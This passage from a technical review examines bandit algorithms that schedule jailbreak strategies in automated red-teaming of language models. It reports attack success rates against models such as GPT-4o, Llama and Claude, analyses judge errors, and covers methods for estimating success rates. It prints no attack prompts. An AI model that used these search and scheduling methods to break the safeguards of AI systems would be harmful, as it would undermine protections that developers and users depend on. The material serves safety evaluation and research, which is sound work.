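Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge here because only 73 of the 330 responses in JailMeter-Eva are successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would score 78%. Timm and colleagues' evaluators are less accurate than JADES, but the successes they report are the most likely in the table to be real, because they make fewer false positives.

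The evaluators' error rates also differ between subjects and targets. The false-positive rate was 7.6% for requests about chemical threats and below 3% in every other area, while the evaluators missed a third of real successes in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. In a random sample of 100 attempts against GPT-5.5, they flagged two successes, both false, so a bandit learning from that sample would have been rewarded only for failed attacks.

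Missed successes matter more when a study requires a high success rate. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area. If their average error rates applied, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for its expected recorded success rate to reach 75%. They acknowledge that they may have undercounted successful attacks.

Human labels contain errors as well. The evaluators initially disagreed with the labelers on 84 of the 600 responses. Reviewers rechecked those cases blind and sided with the evaluators on 18, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. They didn't recheck the responses on which the labelers and evaluators agreed, though both might have made the same mistake on some of those.

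Published figures for judges' accuracy vary much more than those in this table. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three experts at a rate of 0.983, while in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges did little better than chance. The choice of responses probably explains much of the difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels, all for responses that a first judge had already flagged. The paper gives conflicting percentages, but its counts imply that people considered about 78% of them harmless. It then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. One of them, HarmBench's classifier, was right 45% of the time on one target's responses to undisguised requests and 58% on another's, compared with 88% on JailbreakQR in Mu's test. The judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement among them was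 not a reliable safeguard.

Responses may become harder to judge as a bandit campaign proceeds. Early on, most responses from a well-defended target are plain refusals, which judges rarely mistake for successes. As the algorithm concentrates on strategies with recorded successes, more responses are borderline, and the judge's false-positive rate is likely to rise. Validating the judge only on the first few hundred attempts would miss this increase.

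### Checking only the recorded successes

The red team can avoid many of the extra attempts that the judge's mistakes require by having people check the responses it flags. In the example with a true rate of 1%, that means reading 575 responses instead of 10,000. If the reviewers catch every false positive, the only remaining errors are missed successes, and the minimum number of attempts needed to tell a 1% success rate from a 2% one falls from 5,500 to 1,070.

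Human reviewers will miss some of the judge's mistakes. In Doumbouya and colleagues' test, 9% of the responses that people marked as harmful went against the consensus. Reviewers also have to check labels as the campaign runs, because an algorithm that learns from unchecked labels may spend most of its attempts on attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successful before anyone notices.

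## What have red-teaming experiments with bandits found?

Some red-teaming experiments use a bandit to choose from a list of complete strategies short enough to try each one many times. Others use a bandit to search millions of combinations or more, most of which are never tried. In both cases, the size of the reported gain depends a lot on what the researchers compared the bandit with and how many tries they allowed per request.

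### Seventy strategies and fifteen targets

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested bandits on 70 known strategies and 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A language model judged each response as a success or a failure, and was right about 94% of the time on a labeled test set. The researchers collected every target's response to every request under every strategy, about 12 million in all. They could then run any algorithm on the stored outcomes in under 30 seconds. They could also calculate its regret, which a real red team can't do.

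Shukla and colleagues first trained each algorithm on 9,036 requests, with one attempt per request, or about 129 attempts per strategy if spread evenly. They then stopped the learning and measured each algorithm's success rate on 1,239 new requests, again with one attempt each. Compared with uniformly random choice, the success rate was 37 percentage points higher for Thompson sampling and 27 points higher for Exp3.

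The table below comes from a variant of the experiment in which the algorithms learned from five subject areas and were tested on requests from a sixth. The averages in this variant were within about six points of the main results.

| Algorithm | What it sees for each request | Average success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weighted majority | Results of all 70 strategies | 86.2% |
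| Thompson sampling | One result | 84.6% |
| Exp3 | One result | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | One result, plus the text | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | One result, plus the text | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | One result, plus the text | 47.2% |

The first algorithm works much like Exp3 but has full information, which takes 70 attempts per request. Thompson sampling came within two points of it using one attempt per request. With a list this short and thousands of attempts to learn from, seeing only one outcome per request lowers performance very little.

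By these figures, random choice succeeded roughly 47% of the time, hardly better than the 44% for sending the test requests with no strategy. The single strategy with the best average across all targets succeeded 73% of the time. Thompson sampling does better because it can settle on a different strategy for each target. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, that single strategy worked only 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 49%.

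The last three algorithms are contextual. They use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so they could in principle match the strategy to the request. All three did worse than Thompson sampling, which ignores the request. Shukla and colleagues aren't sure why, but suspect a mismatch between the embeddings and the way the algorithms make predictions.

Their exploration settings probably matter too. They used the values that theory recommends, which make SquareCB explore very heavily. Even if each of the other 69 strategies looked 40 points worse than the leader, SquareCB would still choose one of them about 74% of the time. Exp3 has a milder version of the same problem. At its recommended setting, it makes about 14% of its choices at random, however much it has learned. Thompson sampling has no such setting, and explores less as its estimates improve.

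Without the learning phase, the algorithms started directly on the 1,239 test requests and had only about 18 attempts per strategy. Success rates fell sharply for the algorithms that receive only one result, while the full-information algorithm did about as well as before.

Shukla and colleagues also report an average success rate of up to 97% when each request gets five tries, each with a different strategy, and is counted as broken if any try works. If tries were independent, choosing strategies at random, which works 47% of the time per try, would reach 96% in five. Tries aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others, and random choice did score lower than the bandits. But the algorithms had stopped learning by this point, so the rise over the single-try rate comes entirely from the extra tries.

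A much simpler plan is to test all 70 strategies on the same 129 requests and keep the best one. Shukla and colleagues argue that this is risky. They searched for an ordering of the requests that would make this plan fail, and on one target they found one that led to a strategy with a 5.1% success rate, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% on the same ordering. But a red team can shuffle its requests first, and each strategy's measured success rate would then have a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points.

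What a bandit learns on one model can be useful on another. Attack choices that Exp3 learned on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters succeeded 87% of the time on the 27-billion version, only two percentage points less than if it had learned on the larger model. In the one test on a closed model, choices learned on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 21% of the time on Grok, and the rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day.

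### Ten styles, with one try or ten

The number of tries matters even more in the results of *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained ten versions of a small language model to write attacks, each in a different style. For each attempt, a bandit chooses which version writes the attack, and its reward is a safety classifier's verdict on the target's response. They tested an upper-confidence-bound rule and a simpler one called ε-greedy, which picks the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise.

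The table shows their results on GPT-4o as the share of the 104 test requests for which at least one try succeeded.

| Method | One try per request | Ten tries per request |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Atoxia | 48.2% | 82.4% |
| Red-Bandit, ε-greedy | 36.6% | 85.6% |
| Red-Bandit, upper confidence bound | 29.8% | 93.3% |

AdvPrompter and Atoxia also train a language model to write attacks, but they prepare their attacks on a different model and don't adapt to GPT-4o. Ziakas and colleagues copied both rows from the Atoxia paper.

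With one try per request, the bandit has only 104 attempts to learn about ten styles, so it spends much of the test exploring. With ten tries, the upper-confidence version goes from well behind Atoxia to well ahead, with a 93.3% success rate. The extra tries alone could explain this gain, since ten independent tries with a 29.8% chance of success each would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

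The bandit also hardly specialized. In the ten-try test, it used its most common style in 24% of attempts and each of the others in 7% to 10%. The formula would lead us to expect this, because after 1,040 attempts, the margin of error for a style used 104 times is still 0.37, probably more than the difference between most styles. Using the styles almost evenly may well improve ten-try scores, since a request that fails in one style may succeed in another. If so, a fixed rotation through the ten styles might do just as well.

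Ziakas and colleagues compared the bandit with uniform choice on Llama-3.1-8B, with one try per request. The ε-greedy version succeeded on 58.7% of requests and uniform choice on 55.8%, a difference of three requests out of 104. The bandit helped more when the attack-writing model had no special training, raising the success rate from 38.5% to 50.9%. Most of Red-Bandit's advantage over an untrained model with uniform choice therefore seems to come from the training.

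The paper also suggests using the bandit's choices to diagnose each target's weaknesses, but the two rules gave different diagnoses. On GPT-4o, ε-greedy used one style in 46% of its attempts, while the upper-confidence rule used it in 7%. An algorithm that settles early on one style may have done so because of a few lucky successes rather than a weakness in the target.

All the GPT-4o figures use a very lenient judge, which counts any response without a common refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer is evasive or useless. Ziakas and colleagues chose it to match the earlier papers, and used a trained classifier in a second test with different requests. On Llama-2-7B with ten tries, the upper-confidence version scored 99.0% with phrase matching and 65.5% in the second test. Because both the judge and the requests changed, we can't say how much of the drop comes from each.

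### Bandit planners in a tournament

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition between teams that attack AI coding assistants and teams that defend them. Each attempt is a whole conversation, so attempts use a lot of resources. A planner decides which of the system's seven strategies to use next.

To choose a planner, the team ran simulations on three general-purpose models. Each simulation began with 200 conversations that rotated through the seven strategies, or about 29 per strategy. The planner then controlled another 200. The table shows the share of these 200 that the team's own automated judges counted as successful.

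| Planner | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 78.0% | 29.0% | 80.0% |
| ε-greedy | 85.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% |
| Upper confidence bound | 84.0% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |

On Claude, Thompson sampling more than doubled the success rate. On the other two models, the planners added between 5 and 7.5 percentage points, which is about two standard errors or less with 200 conversations each. These models left less room for improvement because most of the strategies already worked. Even on Claude, the gain is smaller over the whole campaign. If the first 200 conversations succeeded at the rotation's rate of 29%, Thompson sampling's success rate over all 400 would be about 50%.

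This is nevertheless the clearest evidence for bandits on a short list, because the comparison changes only the planner and keeps the strategies, judges and number of conversations the same. The planners scored about the same but behaved quite differently. On Llama, ε-greedy used one strategy in 147 of its 200 conversations, while the upper-confidence rule used no strategy in more than 57. Horal and colleagues chose the upper-confidence rule for the tournament because they wanted variety.

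The tournament results don't isolate the planner's contribution, because the strategies, the defenders and the planning all changed between rounds. In the first round, with four strategies and no planner, the system succeeded in 27.83% of conversations. In the second, with seven strategies and a planner, its success rate was 34.93%, the second-highest of any team. In the third, after the defending teams strengthened their models, the rate fell to 12.29%. Within the second round, it ranged from 15.5% against the strongest defender to 66% against the weakest.

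For the third round, the team added a second planner, which picks one of ten categories of harmful request. This turns the problem into a small combinatorial one, with a slot for the strategy and a slot for the category. But each of the five strategies that use the categories has its own bandit, so a category's success with one strategy has no effect on its use with another. That leaves 50 pairs to learn about in 200 conversations, or at most four per pair on average. An additive model would have had only 15 contributions to estimate.

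In a simulation on Llama-3.1-8B, rotating through the ten categories succeeded in 84% of conversations. The best category planner, ε-greedy, succeeded in 87.5%, a difference of seven conversations in 200. The upper-confidence rule chose each category almost equally often and succeeded in 85%.

### Programs that a language model proposes

Doumbouya and colleagues were among the first to apply bandits to combined attacks, with their 2024 system h4rm3l. In h4rm3l, a strategy is a short program that applies several text transformations, or components, one after another. A program can chain any number of components, with no fixed slots, and adjust their settings, so nobody could list all the strategies.

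The bandit doesn't choose a strategy directly. It chooses examples to show to a language model, which then writes new programs. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks 15 programs from a pool of examples.
2. A language model reads them and proposes 20 new programs.
3. The system tries each valid proposal on five requests, and the share of successes becomes its score.
4. Proposals that score above the pool's average join the pool.

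Doumbouya and colleagues compared choosing the examples uniformly at random with two bandit methods. The first bandit method favors programs that scored well themselves. The second favors programs if the proposals that the language model wrote after seeing them scored well. In tests on GPT-4o, both bandit methods beat random choice, and the first worked better. By the tenth round, or at most 1,000 attempts, the first method's 20 best programs had an average score above 80%.

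That average is probably too high, because each program was tested on only five requests. Suppose the search had produced 200 programs, each of which worked half the time. By luck, about six would succeed on all five requests and about 31 on four. The top 20 would then average 86% instead of 50%. Similar inflation affects all three methods, so their ranking may still be right, but the scores are poor estimates of how often the programs succeed.

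The researchers retested some of the best programs on 50 requests each. The highest success rates were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama-3-70B and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. The Claude figure isn't comparable with the others because Anthropic had noticed the experiments and added extra safety filters to the researchers' account.

The second method resembles Thompson sampling but differs from it in one important way. For a program with score s, at round t, it draws a value from

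Beta(λts, λt(1 − s)),

where λ is a constant, and programs with higher values are more likely to be chosen. The mean of this distribution is the program's score, and the spread shrinks as t grows. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the spread shrinks only when an arm gets more attempts. Here a program from round 50 still has only five results behind its score, but the algorithm treats the score as far more certain than it would have in round 2. A lucky program can therefore keep its high standing. The third method does collect more evidence over time, since each new batch of offspring updates the distribution, but it came second.

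The language model's proposals depend heavily on the components available. In one test, Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the specialized components with two very general ones that could express the same transformations. After 80 rounds, the 20 best programs still scored below 70% on average. The language model seems to have needed ready-made components with helpful names.

### Choosing from 672 million pairs

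Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, use fixed lists of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for presenting them, taken from an earlier system called WildTeaming. WildTeaming combines a request with tactics at random and has a language model write an attack from the result. Zymet and colleagues instead use a bandit to choose the combination.

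One request and two tactics would give over eight trillion combinations. The main experiments used one request and one tactic, which gives about 672 million. In the terms used so far, the strategy has two slots, request and tactic, each with a very large number of options.

For each attempt, the system draws 500 combinations at random. It compresses sentence embeddings of each combination's request and tactic to ten numbers each. A small neural network with 2,201 weights predicts the chance of success from these 20 numbers. The system also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, then draws a value from a normal distribution with the prediction as its mean and the uncertainty as its spread. It tries the combination with the highest value, records 1 for success or 0 for failure, and updates the network. This is Thompson sampling with a neural network in place of separate records for each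 arm.

The variance of a prediction is

Σᵢ λgᵢ² / (λ + Gᵢ),

where gᵢ measures how much the prediction would change if weight i changed slightly, and Gᵢ is the sum of gᵢ² over all earlier attempts. A combination gets a wide distribution if it depends on weights that past attempts have hardly tested. The constant λ controls how long the uncertainty lasts. When λ is small, a few attempts are enough to make the fraction tiny, and the system soon relies on its predictions. When λ is 1, it keeps exploring for longer.

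The system never reuses a combination that has already succeeded, though it may reuse the request with a different tactic. It scores 500 combinations per attempt, so in 10,000 attempts it scores at most five million, less than 1% of the total. Scoring 1,000 or 1,500 per attempt brought no measurable improvement.

The next table shows results on Llama-3-70B, with Llama Guard 2, another language model, as the judge. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between embeddings, so lower values mean more variety.

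| 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B | Random choice | Bandit, λ = 1 | Bandit, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attempts | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |
| Similarity of successful requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

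Random choice is a good baseline because it uses the same lists, attack writer, target and judge as the bandit. The bandit also succeeded more often than random choice on the other two targets. On Mistral-7B, random choice succeeded 25.2% of the time, and the two bandit settings succeeded 36.3% and 56.7% of the time. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 18.3%, 24.7% and 55.8%.

But the bandit could have reached 45.0% partly by picking requests that the target is less likely to refuse, because here it chooses the request as well as how to present it. In the running example, the red team draws its requests from a fixed pool and the bandit chooses only how to present them. The low-λ bandit had five times as many successes as random choice but only 22% more different requests among them, so it used each successful request about four times on average. Its successes also leaned towards medical and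 health topics. With λ = 1, the bandit had far fewer successes in total than with low λ, but they covered more different requests, 53% more than random choice.

Tactics, by contrast, were almost as varied on Mistral-7B as with random choice: the more focused bandit used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, compared with about 500 for random choice. Zymet and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets guard against certain kinds of request more than certain kinds of tactic. If so, much of what the network learned was which requests to send.

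They also tested whether a bandit trained on one model works on another. A bandit trained on Mistral-7B with λ = 1 succeeded 18.4% of the time on Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 15.5% for the bandit trained on Llama itself. The low-λ bandit reached 25.4%, well short of 45.0% but nearly three times the rate of random choice. Some of this transfer may have occurred because Llama Guard 2 judged the attempts on both targets, so whatever a bandit learned about what makes the judge record a success would also apply to the second target.

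Adding slots made learning harder. With three tactics per request, there are more than 10¹⁷ combinations, and the network needs 4,201 weights. On Llama-3.3-70B, the success rate fell from 55.8% with one tactic to 37.1% with three, which was still twice the rate for random choice. The number of different requests that succeeded rose from 1,900 to 2,725.

A network this small can cover so many combinations only if similar texts get similar embeddings. Zymet and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B by comparing two kinds of embedding. SBERT embeddings come from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, and BERT embeddings come from a model without that training. The bandit learned faster and reached a higher success rate with SBERT embeddings. It also learned faster when each embedding had ten numbers instead of 50. Adding a second hidden layer to the network did not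 improve results.

The bandit itself adds little time or computation. A campaign of 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B took 10 to 12 hours and 100 to 120 GPU hours, almost all of it to run the three language models that write, answer and judge the attacks. Choosing strategies at random took about as long.

### One hundred and fifty tries per request

Zymet and colleagues also tested their system on a fixed set of 400 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They trained the bandit for 10,000 attempts on the WildTeaming lists and then froze it. For each HarmBench request, the bandit could choose only the tactic and had up to 150 attempts. It succeeded on 100% of the requests against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The best of the other methods in their comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2%.

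In this test, the bandit can't pick easy requests. However, the figures for the other methods come from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper, so the attack writers and other details of the set-up may differ. There is also no result for choosing tactics at random, which would show what the bandit adds.

With 150 attempts, random choice might do very well. If every attempt had the same chance of success on every request, a chance of only 1.8% would be enough to succeed on 93.4% of requests. Random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time on the same target in the main experiment, although with different requests and a different judge. Some HarmBench requests are surely much harder than others, so random choice would do worse than this calculation suggests, but the published table isn't enough to tell how much worse.

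As with Best-of-N, the judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the judge has a 78% chance of marking at least one of 150 attempts as a success for a request that the target model never fulfills.

### What connects one strategy to another

The three systems with short lists mostly don't share information between strategies. They keep a separate record for each strategy, and Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence rule works well because there are enough attempts to test each one. The contextual algorithms in Shukla and colleagues' test do share information, through embeddings, but they did worse than the algorithms that don't.

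The two systems with large search spaces both use language models to apply what they learn from one success to similar cases. In h4rm3l, a language model generates new programs similar to the successful ones. In Zymet and colleagues' system, embeddings place similar texts close together, so a success with one request raises the predicted chance of success with similar ones. Unlike ComBand, neither system estimates each component's contribution separately.

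ComBand would be a poor choice for Zymet and colleagues' lists, which contain 63,811 components. A campaign of 10,000 random attempts would use each request 0.2 times on average and each tactic 0.75 times, so most components would never be tried. In the running example, each component gets about 1,000 attempts. Embeddings are most useful when there are too many components to test each one.

An arXiv search for red-teaming systems built on combinatorial bandits, covering papers from June 2025 onwards, found only Red-Bandit, RedTWIZ and a system by Zymet and colleagues. None of them uses ComBand or dynamic programming, and neither do h4rm3l or Shukla and colleagues, so none of the five directly tests a scheduler that does. A single search can't rule out that one exists.

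These experiments also provide little evidence on whether the additive model suits real attacks. The closest evidence comes from Doumbouya and colleagues, who found that the average success rate of 10,460 generated programs generally rose with the number of components in them. That fits an additive model in which most components help, but it also fits the logistic model. The search also favored successful programs throughout, so the longer programs may have done better partly because they were derived from better ones.

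None of the five studies tested a model that was at the frontier in late 2026. Zymet and colleagues' newest target dates from 2024, and the newest in Shukla and colleagues' main experiment dates from 2025. This matters because a bandit needs some successes to learn from. On Zymet and colleagues' hardest target, random choice succeeded in 876 of 10,000 attempts. If it succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts against a better-defended model, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes, and the network would have very little to learn from.

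## Should the schedule maximise successes, and can its success rate be reported?

Regret gives a repeated success the same weight as the first. Once an algorithm has found a strategy that works 30% of the time, it can keep its regret low by repeating that strategy thousands of times. This suits a company that earns money from every click on an advertisement. A red team may instead want a first success to show that the target can fail at all, the best strategy, a list of distinct weaknesses to fix, or an estimate of how often the target fails.

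Suppose a red team has five strategies, each exploiting a different weakness, and tries two schedules of 200 attempts on the same target. One schedule favors whatever has worked so far, and the other rotates through the five strategies. The table gives successes and attempts.

| Strategy | True success rate | Focused schedule | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 5% | 0 / 10 | 2 / 40 |
| W | 10% | 1 / 10 | 4 / 40 |
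| X | 20% | 33 / 160 | 8 / 40 |
| Y | 25% | 1 / 10 | 11 / 40 |
| Z | 0% | 0 / 10 | 0 / 40 |
| Total | | 35 / 200 | 25 / 200 |
| First success | | attempt 3 | attempt 8 |

The focused schedule has more successes and an earlier first success, although the early success is luck because there were no results yet to guide the choice. It does worse on the other three goals. Its results make X look like the best strategy, while the rotation's correctly show that Y is. It exposes three weaknesses, one fewer than the rotation. Its overall success rate is 17.5%, which is further from the five strategies' average of 12% than the rotation's 12.5%.

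### A first success

The closest formal problem is good-arm identification. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017) defines an arm as good if its success probability reaches a chosen threshold, and requires an algorithm to report each good arm as soon as it has enough evidence. This is a stricter standard than recording one success, which could be due to luck or a judge's mistake.

*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) distinguishes finding a good arm from proving that it is good. If m of n arms are close to the best, an algorithm needs to sample about n/m arms on average to find one. To prove that an arm is close to the best, it has to try all n, because any untried arm might be far better. In the running example, 1,270 of the million strategies succeed at least 20% of the time, so a random search would come across one in about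 every 790 strategies, though it would need to try each strategy several times to recognize a good one. In a simulation with 9,061 cartoon captions that people had rated as funny or not, the paper's algorithm settled on a near-best caption several orders of magnitude sooner than a standard algorithm designed to prove that its choice is good.

Both papers treat arms as unrelated, so their results don't use shared components. Shared components don't help ComBand reach its first success either. The version that counts successes learns nothing from a failure, so it chooses at random until something works. In the running example, this takes about 25 attempts on average. Thompson sampling learns from failures, but only slowly when nearly everything fails.

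### The best strategy

Finding the best strategy is called best-arm identification, or combinatorial pure exploration when the strategies share components. The algorithm is scored only on whether it picks the right strategy at the end, not on how many attacks succeed along the way.

*Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Full-Bandit or Partial Linear Feedback* (Du, Kuroki and Chen, 2020) gave the first algorithm for this problem that adapts to its results, runs in polynomial time and works for general rules about which components can go together. The algorithm assumes the additive model. It first draws strategies from a fixed distribution and estimates the components' contributions by least squares, until the leading strategy is clearly ahead of the one ranked d + 1, where d is the number of unknown contributions. It then keeps only the top d strategies, and repeatedly tests those that remain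 and drops the worse half.

The number of attempts needed depends mainly on the gaps between the best strategy and its closest rivals. In the running example, they trail by 4.8 percentage points. For 95% confidence, one term of Du and colleagues' bound comes to about 190,000 attempts, ignoring constants, yet 5,000 random attempts give a 95% chance of picking the right component in every slot. The bound is so much larger partly because it allows for noisier outcomes than rare successes, and partly because the algorithm must determine when to stop without being given the gaps in advance. A red team with a fixed budget can use all its attempts and then choose the strategy that performed best.

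Deciding when to stop is also computationally hard. *Polynomial-time Algorithms for Multiple-arm Identification with Full-bandit Feedback* (2019) explains that the usual stopping test requires finding the strategy whose estimate is most uncertain. That uncertainty is a sum over pairs of components, so finding the strategy is hard for the same reason as optimising a model in which all pairs interact.

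The theory is more complete when each component returns its own result than when only the overall result is visible (full-bandit feedback). *Efficient Pure Exploration for Combinatorial Bandits with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Jourdan, Mutný and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for the first case that needs the fewest possible attempts as the required confidence approaches 100%. For full-bandit feedback, Du and colleagues match the lower bound only on some families of problems, and only up to a logarithmic factor.

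### Many distinct weaknesses

A developer who has already seen one weakness exploited fifty times gains little from seeing it again. Success rates can hide such repetition. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, found that the defense that lowered the success rate most did not remove the largest number of distinct vulnerabilities. Zymet and colleagues' more focused bandit had nearly three times as many successes as their exploratory one, but with fewer different requests.

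*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) studies a similar goal, finding as many different items as possible by querying several sources. Its algorithm, Good-UCB, estimates the chance that a source's next item will be new using Good and Turing's method, which divides the number of items seen exactly once by the number of queries. Suppose one framing has produced 30 successes in 100 attempts, all from the same two weaknesses. Another has produced six successes in 100 attempts, four of them from weaknesses seen only once. The estimates are 0% and 4%, so Good-UCB would favor the second framing (before adding its margin for uncertainty), whereas an algorithm that minimizes regret would favor the first.

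To use Good-UCB, the red team has to record which weakness each success exploited, which a judge's 0 or 1 doesn't show. It also keeps a separate estimate for each source, so it could handle the ten components of one slot but not a million strategies.

Most research on full-bandit feedback treats diminishing returns differently. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (Tajdini, Jain and Jamieson, 2023) considers an algorithm that picks a set of up to k items each round and sees one noisy score for the set. The score is submodular, meaning an item adds less to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. With exact scores, adding the most helpful item at each step reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. With noisy scores, the paper measures regret against a similar step-by-step choice and shows that regret over T rounds must grow as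 T^(2/3) until campaigns become very long. For sets of six items out of 60 and 10,000 rounds, its upper bound on regret is about 9,900, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the maximum possible regret is 10,000.

Here the returns diminish within one set, and each round starts afresh. When a red team is looking for new weaknesses, returns diminish from one attempt to the next, so the result would apply only if each round tested a whole batch of strategies and produced a single score for the batch.

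### Why the raw success rate doesn't measure the target

Estimating how often the target fails may look like the easiest goal, since every campaign ends with a success rate. But in the running example, one unchanged target gives very different rates over 10,000 attempts:

| Schedule | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4% |
| ComBand with its theoretical settings | 6.6% |
| 5,000 random attempts, then the apparent best strategy | 17% |
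| The best strategy throughout | 30% |

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts and the strategy set. If the third schedule ran for 100,000 attempts with the same 5,000 at the start, its rate would rise to about 28%. Adding ten more ordinary components to each slot would lower the rate for random choice from 4% to 2.6%. Human red teams have similar problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results depend on who is in the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, and that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

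Success rates for single strategies can also be misleading. Suppose a strategy works 20% of the time, and the red team tries it once, then nine more times only if the first attempt succeeds. In 80% of campaigns, its record is zero out of one. In the other 20%, its success rate averages 28%, because the first attempt is always a success. The average over all campaigns is therefore 5.6%, well below the true 20%. Bandit algorithms have a milder version of this effect. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that many of them bias averages downward. A strategy with a lucky start gets more attempts, which bring its average back to the true rate, but the average of one with an unlucky start may never recover. In the log above, strategy Y stayed at one success in ten under the focused schedule.

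Other habits push the figures up. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that stopping after a good result and reporting whichever arm looks best both have this effect. If a team tries a strategy until it first succeeds and reports one success out of N attempts, the reported rate averages μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), where μ is the true rate. A strategy that works 10% of the time would, on average, be reported as working 26% of the time. To avoid the bias from reporting the best-looking arm, the team can retest the chosen strategy with a fixed number of new attempts.

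The downward bias may be small if each strategy gets many attempts. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derive a formula for its size in long campaigns. For a strategy that succeeds half the time but isn't the best, the formula puts the bias under UCB1 at about 12% of a standard error after 10,000 attempts and still about 10% after a million. More exploration would reduce the bias but increase regret.

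### Correcting the rate with propensities

A red team can correct for its own choices if the algorithm picks strategies at random and records their propensities. The team first decides which fixed mix of strategies the rate should describe, such as all strategies equally often. Let π(x) be the share of strategy x in that mix, qₜ(x) its propensity at attempt t, and Yₜ the recorded 0 or 1. The inverse-propensity estimate is

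(1/T) Σₜ Yₜ π(xₜ)/qₜ(xₜ).

Take two strategies, A and B, which succeed 40% and 10% of the time, so an equal mix succeeds 25% of the time. The schedule comes from Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*: choose evenly for the first half, then give 90% of the probability to whichever strategy has done better. With 1,000 attempts and exactly average luck, the log would be:

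| | Propensity | Attempts | Successes | Successes ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first half | 0.5 | 250 | 100 | 200 |
| B, first half | 0.5 | 250 | 25 | 50 |
| A, second half | 0.9 | 450 | 180 | 200 |
| B, second half | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 50 |

The raw success rate is 310 out of 1,000, or 31%. The last column adds up to 500. Multiplying that total by 0.5, each strategy's share of the mix, and dividing by 1,000 gives 25%.

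As in Exp3, dividing by the propensity makes the estimate right on average. Its mean is the sum of π(x)p(x) over the strategies, which is the success rate of the mix. Hadad and colleagues show that this still holds when the propensities depend on earlier results. They point out that an ordinary average divides by the number of times the strategy was tried, which depends on chance, while this estimate divides by the fixed number T. The team therefore has to choose T in advance. The estimate also counts only recorded successes, so it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

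### When propensities are tiny

Now suppose the second half gives B a propensity of 0.001 instead of 0.1. In about 95% of campaigns, B has no successes in those 500 attempts, and its estimated success rate is about 5%. In the rest, a single success counts as 1,000, and the estimate is about 105%. The average estimate across campaigns is still the correct 10%, but no campaign's estimate is close to that.

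Hadad and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to attempts made when a strategy's propensity was very low. This adds a small bias that disappears in long experiments, and makes ordinary confidence intervals valid under certain conditions. It can't help with a strategy that the algorithm has stopped trying. Wang and colleagues note that the method also doesn't work for upper-confidence-bound rules, because those rules choose without randomness, so every strategy except the chosen one has a propensity of zero. Thompson sampling chooses at random but doesn't calculate its propensities, and with a million strategies, most would be too small to estimate by repeating the draw. ComBand can calculate them exactly from its weights.

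Uniform exploration solves much of the problem. If ComBand chooses a strategy uniformly at random on one attempt in five, every strategy has a propensity of at least 0.2 divided by a million. Each success then counts as at most five successes in the estimate for an equal mix of all the strategies. In the running example, the estimate of the 4% average rate would have a standard error of at most 0.45 percentage points after 10,000 attempts.

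The team could also estimate the success rate from the random attempts alone. There would be about 2,000 of them, giving a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. This works with any algorithm, including UCB1 and Thompson sampling, provided that a coin toss decides which attempts are random and the team marks them in the log.

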